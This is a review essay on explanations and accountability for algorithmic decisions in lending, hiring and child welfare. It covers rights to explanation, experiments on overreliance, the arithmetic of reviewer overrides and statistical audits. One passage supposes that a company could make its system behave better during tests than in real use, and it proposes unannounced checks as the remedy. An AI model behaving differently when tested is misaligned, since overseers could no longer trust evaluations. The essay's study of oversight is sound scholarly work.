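Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?*, object that people and bureaucracies can be as mysterious as algorithms. As Vaassen puts it, we rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. A hiring committee might say that a candidate's references were unconvincing, and nobody asks how its members' brains reached that judgment.

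This is a good objection to demanding a full account of an algorithm's inner workings, but none of the four arguments depends on one. Vaassen asks only for the broad patterns that make a difference, and would ask the same of a human committee. Lazar adds that an institution can show what evidence it used, what procedure it followed and whether it treated similar cases alike, without analysing anyone's private motives. The comparison may even support asking more of people, since a committee with a racist implicit bias might consistently mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names and sincerely give other reasons.

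There are also reasons to treat algorithms differently from human decision-makers. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that one algorithm can repeat a decision across thousands of cases, and that nobody can cross-examine it. But an algorithm is easier to test than a person.

### When nobody can supply the reasons

Taylor's more serious objection is that people often want explanations that nobody can provide. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of borrowing. That partly explains the refusal, because it made a difference to the result. But the applicant may want to know why it made a difference. The bank might value a long history as evidence of responsible borrowing, or the history might matter only because it tends to go with wealth. Relying on it as a sign of wealth is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. To judge whether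 the decision was fair, the applicant would need to know the reason for using borrowing history.

Even the factors that made a difference to a complex system's decision may be impossible to identify reliably. Taylor also doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for its reasons, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained. The company may have had reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Finally, explanations detailed enough to satisfy all these demands would expose institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced, which makes a right to such explanations harder to defend.

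Taylor therefore proposes judging opaque systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it does so. But Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy or fairness. It looks most promising for patterns across a population, such as one group's higher rate of mistaken refusals. It would do little for a student preparing to apply to GOV-1, since she could know who got the jobs last year and still not know what to do differently.

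The objection also works better against some kinds of opacity than others. If a bank could explain why it includes borrowing history but keeps its reasons secret, shifting the focus to outcomes would excuse the bank too easily.

### Costs and small decisions

Explanations take time and money to provide and effort to understand. Vredenburgh describes a dilemma in which a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, while a detailed one may be unreadable without help. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would solve both problems but take too many resources. Vredenburgh instead proposes general rules and experts whom people can consult for free. An expert who hears from many applicants can also recognise a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

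Even so, Vredenburgh does not think people have a right to an explanation of every decision. The right does not apply when little is at stake. When a system distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, the right rules out procedures too opaque for people to learn how to meet the rules. When it distributes other important benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough, provided everyone is equally well placed to compete. By this standard, a lender should usually explain more about a refusal than an employer whose vacancy is one of many.

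However, assessing the stakes one decision at a time can be misleading. One rejection may matter little if there are plenty of other jobs, but Behm faced a personality test at every employer he tried. Vredenburgh's proposal can partly account for this, since evidence of a troubling pattern can oblige decision-makers to justify their procedure even if they did not have to explain each rejection.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that decision subjects have no such right in most cases. In their view, the most plausible versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that some unjustified decisions can be caught only through an explanation, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Harmful errors in credit files do not refute this argument. They are not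 especially rare, as the Federal Trade Commission's study showed, but a copy of the file could reveal many of them without an explanation of the score.

### When an explanation gives the state more power

An explanation may also give power to whoever provides it. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Pamuk makes this argument about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have reversed a decision. These explanations help people get what they want, but they also let the state influence how those people live. People usually receive only a few of the possible options, and whoever designs the search for options chooses which ones they see.

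Some American agencies use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system generating requirements that parents must meet to keep or regain custody of their child, such as arriving on time for appointments, stopping drinking, getting mental health treatment or moving house. With so much at stake, parents would have little choice but to try, even if they could not see how the change would make their child safer. The burden would fall most heavily on poor families, who have disproportionate contact with child protection services.

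A social worker can impose the same conditions, but Pamuk thinks an algorithm makes matters worse. Parents can question a social worker in person, and her demands are more likely to make sense to them. When people follow an algorithm's recommendations, they also reinforce the patterns it relies on, which makes the system harder to reform.

The example is imaginary, and the parents would hardly be better off if the agency took their child and set no conditions. It is a strong argument against giving people instructions without reasons, but a weaker one against an agency that offers several options, explains how each would protect the child and lets parents dispute them.

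Pamuk doesn't think releasing technical details would solve the problem, because the public would then depend on experts to interpret them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has published a great deal about its child-welfare screening tool and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk argues that officials have not publicly justified the choices and trade-offs behind it.

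Pamuk instead proposes a system-level justification, in which officials would explain publicly why they set up a system, why it pursues a particular target, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. A child-protection agency, for example, would have to defend how many families it is willing to investigate needlessly to find one child in danger. Citizens would judge the justification by their own political standards and could press for changes through public hearings, the media or protest.

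Pamuk's best example is the algorithm Britain used to grade exams in 2020. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with previous years. The public could then connect those aims with the harm to good students at large state schools, whose grades the algorithm lowered most. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. Pamuk argues that the algorithm would have passed Lazar's tests, because it was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. Pamuk and Lazar may disagree less than this suggests, since Lazar also wants designers to disclose the value judgements they build into their systems.

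A system-level justification does little to help a mother whose file contains another family's police report. She could learn why the county uses the tool and how it affects different groups, and still not know why it flagged her child.

### Evidence as well as explanation

Even if the mother knew why, she would still have to prove that the report was not about her. Stewart argues that research on accountability has concentrated on helping people understand decisions and neglected the evidence they need to challenge them. A person cannot tell from a risk score of 0.73 whether the system used the right records, treated similar people the same way, or would have produced a different result after a correction.

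To support this argument, Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. The disputes came from legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, academic surveys, journalism and advocacy groups. Stewart recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Those with "full" access had the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Those with "partial" access had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the challenger, a court order or a formal regulatory finding.

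| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full access appear to do worse than those with partial access because of six cases against online platforms. The challengers in those cases had detailed evidence about the algorithms, but Stewart attributes their defeats to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for much of what users post. Evidence can therefore get a complaint heard, but the law may still not recognise the complaint.

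Stewart also compared cases by the quality of the organisation's explanation. Among challengers with access to evidence, 94% succeeded after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

These figures do not show that access to evidence causes success, and Stewart says so. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart also included regulators' actions that had ended in a consent decree, a settlement above $50,000 or a formal finding. These are much the same results that Stewart counted as success, so many of these cases were bound to qualify. Borderline cases were counted as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, and people who can do that probably have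 stronger cases anyway.

The group without access is small, and Stewart reports one success among 11 resolved cases in one place and one among 13 in another. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, 94% of the judgements about access were the same, but this doesn't show whether other coders would agree. The comparison of explanations is weaker still because it rests on very few cases without evidence.

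In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an age discrimination case after the US employment regulator used results across many applicants to show that the company's software filtered out people over 55. By contrast, Eric Loomis could not check how COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had weighed the facts about him. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in his sentencing.

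Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation". After an unfavourable decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own record to the same version of the model and see how her score changed. She would choose what to test, whereas in an ordinary counterfactual explanation the organisation chooses which changes to report. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, aged 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This result would give her grounds for appeal and oblige the employer to justify the difference, but it would not automatically reverse the decision.

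Most people would need help to choose good tests, and Stewart suggests standard sets of changes and publicly funded testing services. A company might also make its system behave better during tests than in real use, much as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests, so regulators would have to run unannounced checks. The loan applicant could use the procedure to remove one missed payment and see her score rise from 40 to 50. That would prove that she was refused the loan because of the missed payment, but she would still need the credit bureau's records to prove that it was someone else's.

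## Whether the person relying on an output needs its reasons

A loan officer may need the reasons for a score of 40 even if the applicant never asks for them. The moral argument, which philosophers have developed, is that she can't answer for a decision she doesn't understand. The practical argument is that she will catch more of the system's mistakes if she can see how it reached its outputs. Experimenters have spent years testing this second argument, with mostly discouraging results.

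### From responsibility to reasons

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) presents the moral argument through an invented human resources manager, Herbert, and a Black applicant, April. If Herbert turned April down for a management job because of her race and gender, he would be to blame. If a fully automated system ranked her last for the same reasons, perhaps nobody would be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close it partly because people decide more carefully when others can blame them, and partly for April's sake. Victims of a natural disaster have nobody to be angry with, but many people contributed to the system that harmed April, so she should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends.

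The developers and the managers who bought the system didn't make the decision about April, so they are at most indirectly responsible, through some earlier fault, and there may be no such fault. Even careful testers can fail to foresee how a system will treat an unusual applicant, and even the least biased system anyone could build might treat a few people unfairly. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person often has to make the final decision, with the system's output as a recommendation.

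That person must also know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and unforeseeably electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flicking the switch, but not for the electrocution. Likewise, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation from an accredited system, he knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. He would find out from an explanation that listed her race among the reasons. If the explanation listed her college, hobbies and postcode instead, he might notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates.

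Herbert is in a worse position when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has put April among his top three applicants because of her experience, grades, foreign language and work abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues regard his choice as arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgment. An opaque recommendation is therefore pointless when he agrees with it and undermines the responsibility he is there to bear when he disagrees.

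On this account, the person relying on the output needs a "reason explanation", which gives the main considerations that led the system to its recommendation, in a form they can weigh against their own. The explanation has to be faithful to the system's actual reasons, or it could hide discrimination from them.

Herbert's choice need not be arbitrary if he knows how often he and the system have each been right. Baum and colleagues accept this, but object that the two track records may be equally good, or hard to establish. The second objection is stronger in hiring, where a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

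Herbert may also be responsible for more than the argument allows. In the disagreement, he knows that such systems can have hidden biases. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend is to blame for taking the risk, even though she can't know whether a car is coming. Similarly, Herbert may be to blame for taking a risk with April's application, even if he isn't to blame for discriminating against her. That narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it, because April still can't hold anyone responsible for the discrimination itself.

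An explanation of the output does not always supply the missing knowledge either. The loan officer could have one and still not know that she is refusing someone because of a stranger's debt. Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access fits her case better than a demand for reasons does.

Baum and colleagues would accept full automation where a person has no time to take over, as in some self-driving cars, or where little is at stake, as with film recommendations. They describe explanation as one good way to secure responsibility, and in some settings the best or only one.

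### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that the explanation should go to the person using the system, because that person has to accept or overrule its output. A refused loan applicant may learn that her debts were too high for her income, but only someone who knows lending can judge whether they justified a refusal. Robbins argues that this expertise makes the opaque system unnecessary.

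Suppose a lender spends millions making an opaque model explain itself. The model refuses one applicant because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. It approves another because her debts are low relative to her savings and her income is high relative to her rent. A loan officer can reject the first explanation and accept the second only because she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If those considerations are already known, Robbins says, the lender could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Robbins would keep opaque systems for decisions that need no explanation and use explicit rules for the rest, including loan refusals.

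Someone who can judge reasons can't necessarily write the rules. A loan officer may know that income and missed payments are relevant and that height is not, without knowing whether a missed payment should lower a score by 10 points or 15. The lender needs data on past loans to set those weights, and a model fitted to the data can still be simple enough to read. People can also recognise a good reason they wouldn't have thought of. Herbert didn't know that applicants like April tend to leave quickly, but he could see at once why it would matter.

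Robbins answers this last point. If a diagnostic system cited a patient's eye colour, a doctor couldn't tell whether that was a good reason until researchers had tested it, and once they had, they could add it to the rules. Similarly, the explanation lets Herbert see that the pattern would be relevant if it were real, but to find out whether it is real he needs figures on how long many earlier employees stayed.

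Identifying which decisions can do without an explanation is also harder than Robbins suggests. One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. Robbins gives its accuracy as 93%, against 73% for human operators, and says that it detects heart attacks about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins thinks it cannot cause harm, because the operator would have had to catch any case it misses anyway. But Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators may come to assume there is no heart attack unless the software reports one. They would then miss cases that they would have caught alone. Explaining the alerts would do little to prevent this overreliance, because the missed cases are calls that trigger no alert.

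### Who gets the blame

Explanations might also hide human responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, point out that people blame those who act for bad reasons, so they may start to see a system that gives reasons as something they can blame. Explanations given to the people being decided about, especially counterfactuals, may suggest that those people control the result. If a lender tells a refused applicant that she needed another 5,000 euros of income, the refusal looks like her problem to fix. Developers could exploit both impressions to avoid blame.

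This argument is about what could happen, and a later experiment gives little support to the part about machines. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 Americans read that a company's AI system had rejected Taylor for a job as a software developer. One group read no explanation, a second read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

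The ordinary explanation did not change any of these ratings. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system. In the second study, 406 people read about a hospital's system that gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack, and the sexist explanation again mainly increased blame for people.

This supports part of the case for explanations, because a reason that reveals discrimination can make people angry at those who built and used the system. But in these stories the machine decided alone, so nobody was in Herbert's position. The researchers also didn't ask whether Taylor deserved any blame, so the worry about decision subjects remains untested.

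### How good a reviewer has to be

Knowing the reasons for an output might make the officer responsible for the decision without helping her decide better. Case review improves decisions only if she catches wrong outputs without overturning too many right ones. How many is too many depends on the system's accuracy.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether an applicant will repay. Let a be the share of the system's outputs that are right. A reviewer overrides a share w of the wrong outputs and a share r of the right ones. With only two answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a right one always spoils it. The accuracy after review is

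a − a × r + (1 − a) × w

This is higher than a only if (1 − a) × w is greater than a × r, which means that

w / r > a / (1 − a)

If the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer has to override wrong outputs at more than nine times (0.9/0.1) the rate at which she overrides right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, that ratio has to be more than nineteen.

| System's accuracy | w / r must exceed | If she catches 60% of wrong outputs, she must override fewer than this share of right ones |
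|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

Suppose a lender's system makes 1,000 predictions and gets 950 right. If a reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors but also overturns 38 of the right predictions, or 4%, the lender ends up with 942 correct predictions, eight fewer than without her. To improve on the system's results, more than half of her overrides have to be right. An auditor can check that from a sample of her overrides, provided the correct answers eventually become known.

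The formula weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the reviewer sees only refusals, 95% of them correct, and that wrongly refusing a good applicant does four times as much harm as lending to someone who defaults. She then needs a ratio above 19/4, or 4.75. The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

Decisions can improve even while overreliance gets worse. Suppose the lender starts giving the same reviewer explanations, and she now catches only 20 of the 50 errors but overturns only 19 correct predictions. She follows more wrong outputs than before, yet the number of correct decisions rises from 942 to 951. One criterion in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) counts reliance as excessive when people accept a larger share of outputs than the system gets right. The reviewer now accepts 961 of 1,000 outputs,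 while the system gets 950 right, so she has become overreliant by that criterion.

Something similar happens in real experiments. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023) reports that, in a game and a simulated radiology task, explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, but often made decisions more accurate. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more connected to the AI followed more of its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.22) but were also more accurate (0.26). We therefore learn little from how much people rely on a system unless we also know which outputs they followed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an extreme example in which a system is right two thirds of the time and people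 override a third of its outputs. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on which outputs they override.

### Recent experiments

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The study recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were drawn from 528 people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

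Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Everyone who received advice also saw how each characteristic had counted for or against each applicant. Those advised by the generic system could see that it marked men up and women down, and the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

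Professionals using the generic system were just as likely to follow it as their colleagues were to follow the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality.

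This is close to Herbert's situation, where an explanation was supposed to help. The professionals were in a position to know that the advice was discriminatory, so by Baum and colleagues' standard they had the knowledge that responsibility requires. That made them easier to blame but did not protect the female applicants. Both systems came with explanations, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without any.

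The professionals often overrode the advice. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, whichever system it came from, and those with advice earned no more than those without. Judged by the applicants' performance, their overrides did more harm than good. However, the researchers had trained the models on data from the same group of applicants, which probably made the advice look better than it would on new people.

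The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. An explanation of the output doesn't give people a motive to resist their employer or a rule for when to do so. In its summary, the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). That conclusion is fair for case review, but it would be too broad if it included the people who removed gender and nationality from the fair system. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that experiments comparing the fairness of people, AI and the two together in hiring remain scarce.

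*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had explanations with people who had none. Its 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with an explanation based on Shapley values. The researchers altered some of the cars' details so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one about once in the twelve tasks, and swapped a wrong answer for a correct one 0.6 times.

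Participants who saw explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted it more and considered it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with adopting more wrong advice. Among people with similar trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the system more transparent adopted less wrong advice. In the researchers' statistical model, this association had a strength of −0.255, while those through trust and responsibility had strengths of 0.211 and 0.217. The latter two together outweighed the first, so people who found the system more transparent adopted more wrong advice overall.

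These associations don't prove that transparency caused the mistakes. The correlation between simply having an explanation and adopting wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Still, the result for responsibility gives some support to the earlier worry about blame. The person relying on an explained system may be the one most inclined to shift responsibility onto it.

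*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations of an AI's predictions, some more persuasive than others. Compared with predictions alone, the explanations increased people's average reliance on the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. With persuasive explanations, people took longer to decide and their decision times varied more. They were also less likely to outperform the AI than people who saw a neutral explanation or none.

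More encouragingly, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) found that partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In the study, 264 people tried to find the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths, and another 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations leave some of the work to the reader, which makes it harder to accept a suggestion at a glance.

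In both of those tasks, people can check the answer themselves by adding up the links or rereading the sentence. An officer can't do the same with a prediction that someone will default in three years' time.

### How the evidence developed

The recent experiments build on a distinction that Schemmer and colleagues drew in 2023. Someone who agrees with a wrong output may have been persuaded by it, or may have made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, researchers have to record people's answers before and after they see the advice. They can then measure separately how often people accept good advice when their first answer was wrong and how often they reject bad advice when it was right. Matschak and colleagues measured both kinds of change, which a single agreement figure would have combined, and found that higher trust in the AI was associated with accepting more bad advice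 but not clearly with accepting more good advice.

Another early worry was that good systems make people careless. In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one. This is a problem for the override condition, because reviewers would pay less attention just as the standard they have to meet goes up. However, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study ignored a lot of advice that would have benefited them. A lender therefore can't assume that its reviewers will err in one direction, and has to measure how often they override both right and wrong outputs.

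In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, and explanations made no clear difference. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, but as AI systems improve, fewer reviewers will outperform them. The later experiment with language models suggests that making explanations more readable doesn't change this pattern by itself.

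### Do explanations fail, or only the usual kinds?

On one reading of these results, explanations don't help people catch errors. Because an explanation presents a case for the output, people may take its existence as a sign that the output is right. The disappointing results cover both numerical weights and fluent prose, so it is hard to attribute them to any one format. Practice may not help much either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions cases where oversight succeeded, including one in which child welfare staff corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

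The other reading is that current methods fail to give people an understanding they can use. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it. In five studies with 731 participants, with tasks such as solving mazes, they found that overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. By their argument, an explanation won't reduce overreliance if checking it takes as long as solving the problem, but a path drawn through a difficult maze can help because it saves a lot of work. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier experiments because they didn't make the AI's answer much easier to verify.

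Partial explanations seem to contradict this, since they leave people with more to do than full ones. The two findings are compatible if people need both a reason to check and a check that is easy enough to attempt. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had already found something similar with 199 participants. Three designs that made people think about the AI's explanations reduced overreliance compared with two ordinary kinds of explanation. But people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an employer that chooses software by asking staff what they like could easily pick a less effective one. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

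The effect of an explanation also depends on its content. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) studied people using an AI to answer questions. Highlighting parts of the text had no effect on reliance, but background information from outside sources helped people spot the AI's errors. It also made them more confident in their judgements, including the wrong ones. *Dissenting Explanations* describes a test in which people looking for deceptive reviews followed fewer wrong predictions when they also saw an argument for the opposite conclusion. Their overall accuracy did not fall. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. In the same work, people grew suspicious when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one, but were doubly misled when both were wrong.

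The second reading fits this evidence better, because overreliance does fall under some conditions. But several of the successes have little to do with revealing a system's reasons. Background facts and opposing arguments help because they give people something independent to compare the output with. They don't explain why the system returned its output, and they could be just as useful if the system were completely opaque.

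Herbert's case is different because he can't tell from facts about April's career whether a recommendation rests on her race. He needs a faithful account of what produced the recommendation, or evidence of how the system treats otherwise similar applicants. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had a faithful account, and many of them discriminated anyway. Herbert would also need to care about the answer, and his employer would need to let him act on it.

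How useful an explanation is to the loan officer depends on whether it gives her something to check. "Income contributed −20" does not, but "Two missed payments, reported by this credit bureau on these dates" gives her a record to compare with the bureau's files. If the file is correct and the only question is whether the applicant will repay, she has nothing comparable to check. To improve a system with 95% accuracy, she would then have to override its wrong predictions at more than nineteen times the rate of its right ones, and nothing in these experiments suggests that reading the reasons would enable her to do that. A lender that relies on her to improve such a system should first test whether she can.

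## What oversight of the whole process can and cannot detect

A lender that cannot count on its reviewers to improve a system can still examine the system itself. Before the system handles any applications, the lender has to justify using an algorithm and decide what it should predict. The lender then tests the system, monitors its errors in use, investigates anything unusual, and changes or stops the system if necessary. This process can reveal faults that no single file would show, provided the lender looks for the right faults and has enough data to detect them.

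### Choosing what to predict

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because whoever built and adopted it decided it was fit for some purpose. Outsiders can ask what the purpose is, what the designers assumed, and what convinced them the system was good enough. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could easily dress up to get a loan. Anyone who checked this model against its purpose should reject it, without tracing how it scored a particular person.

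Kroll therefore wants policies to make these choices and assumptions public instead of demanding an explanation of each output. But people can know a system's purpose without knowing what it does. The researchers who built the pneumonia model knew its purpose, yet they had to read its rules to discover that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Kroll accepts that understanding a system may take careful experiments.

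Even a thorough test of accuracy can miss a poor choice of what to predict. A well-known example is the American healthcare algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined its use at a large hospital, which offered extra care to the patients with the highest scores. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked only those predictions would have found little wrong.

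The researchers could detect the algorithm's bias only because they also had data on the patients' health, which gave them a measure of need that did not depend on spending. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The healthcare system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses, so their expected costs understated their needs. Without this disparity, Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, they reduced the bias by 84% on one measure.

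### Finding the lender's second fault

Suppose the imaginary lender wrongly refuses members of one group more often than members of another. Over a year, 6,000 applicants in group A and 1,500 in group B would repay a loan. The lender refuses 300 of those in group A (5%) and 225 of those in group B (15%). All 525 could receive a true explanation of their score, but no explanation would mention the group, since the formula uses only income and missed payments. Counting complaints could even mislead the lender, because more of the wrongly refused people belong to group A.

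An auditor who compares the two groups can find the gap, but only with a large enough sample. The auditor has to judge whether a difference between samples could easily be due to chance, and the standard error indicates how much that difference typically varies from sample to sample. With n people from each group, it is

√( 0.05 × 0.95 / n + 0.15 × 0.85 / n )

For n = 50, the standard error is about 0.059, so the true gap of 0.10 is about 1.7 standard errors. For n = 200, it falls to 0.030, and the gap is about 3.4 standard errors. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance. By this test, an auditor who samples 50 people per group would detect the gap only about 40% of the time. An auditor who samples 200 would detect it more than 90% of the time. With the smaller samples, an auditor could honestly report "no significant difference"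 even though the lender made this mistake three times as often in group B.

These samples contain only people who would have repaid, so the lender can't build them unless it has lent to some applicants it would normally refuse.

Once the auditor has found the gap, investigators have to find its cause. Explanations of single outputs can help with this part of process oversight if investigators collect many of them. Suppose most of the wrongly refused people in group B lost points for missed payments. The investigators could check those payments against the original records. If many belong to other people, the credit bureau may be matching records badly, perhaps because group B has more people with the same surname. If the records are correct, the formula may deduct too much for missed payments that poorly predict whether people in this group will repay. The lender would need better data in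 the first case and a different formula in the second.

Overall figures can also hide differences within a group. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and then draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist 0.786 times as often as men. This is just below 0.80, a threshold American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination.

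The agency's records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An auditor who compared success rates only among recorded candidates would have missed this. The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's result would have depended heavily on its date.

Dividing people into smaller groups makes estimates less certain. Non-binary candidates in Barcelona reached the shortlist less than a third as often as men, but there were only 285 of them. More groups also mean more comparisons, and an auditor who makes 20 comparisons in a perfectly fair system should expect about one to look significant by chance, at the usual 5% level.

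Monitoring can also go wrong when a system influences the data that people use to check it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that wrongly predicts high crime in an area. The police send more officers there, the officers make more arrests, and the arrests seem to confirm the prediction. To test the prediction, the police would need information that does not depend on where the algorithm sends them.

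### An audit that misses the applicant

Suppose the lender fixes the cause and wrongly refuses only 5% of creditworthy applicants in each group, or 300 in group A and 75 in group B. An auditor who compares the groups will now find no gap. But the applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payment may still be among the 375. Correcting her file would reduce the lender's overall rate of wrongful refusals from 5% to 4.99%.

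A different audit could look for false records by checking a random 200 of the 7,500 files against their sources. The sample would have less than a 3% chance of including her file. If the auditor found someone else's payments in four of the 200, the lender would know that about 150 files probably had the same fault, but not which ones. It could make the credit bureau improve its matching, which would protect future applicants. To help people it had already refused, the lender would have to check every file or give each applicant a way to spot the error.

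### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

The applicant may also suspect that the lender made an exception for her or that an employee didn't want her as a customer. Publishing the formula would not settle this, because she couldn't tell whether the lender had used it in her case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an organisation can prove that it used its rule in a particular case, even if it keeps the rule secret.

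They call their goal procedural regularity. The organisation must apply the same rule in every case, and must fix and record that rule before it knows whom it will decide about. Each decision must be reproducible from the rule and the inputs. If a decision involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random numbers. Otherwise, an official running a visa lottery could repeat the draw until a favourite won.

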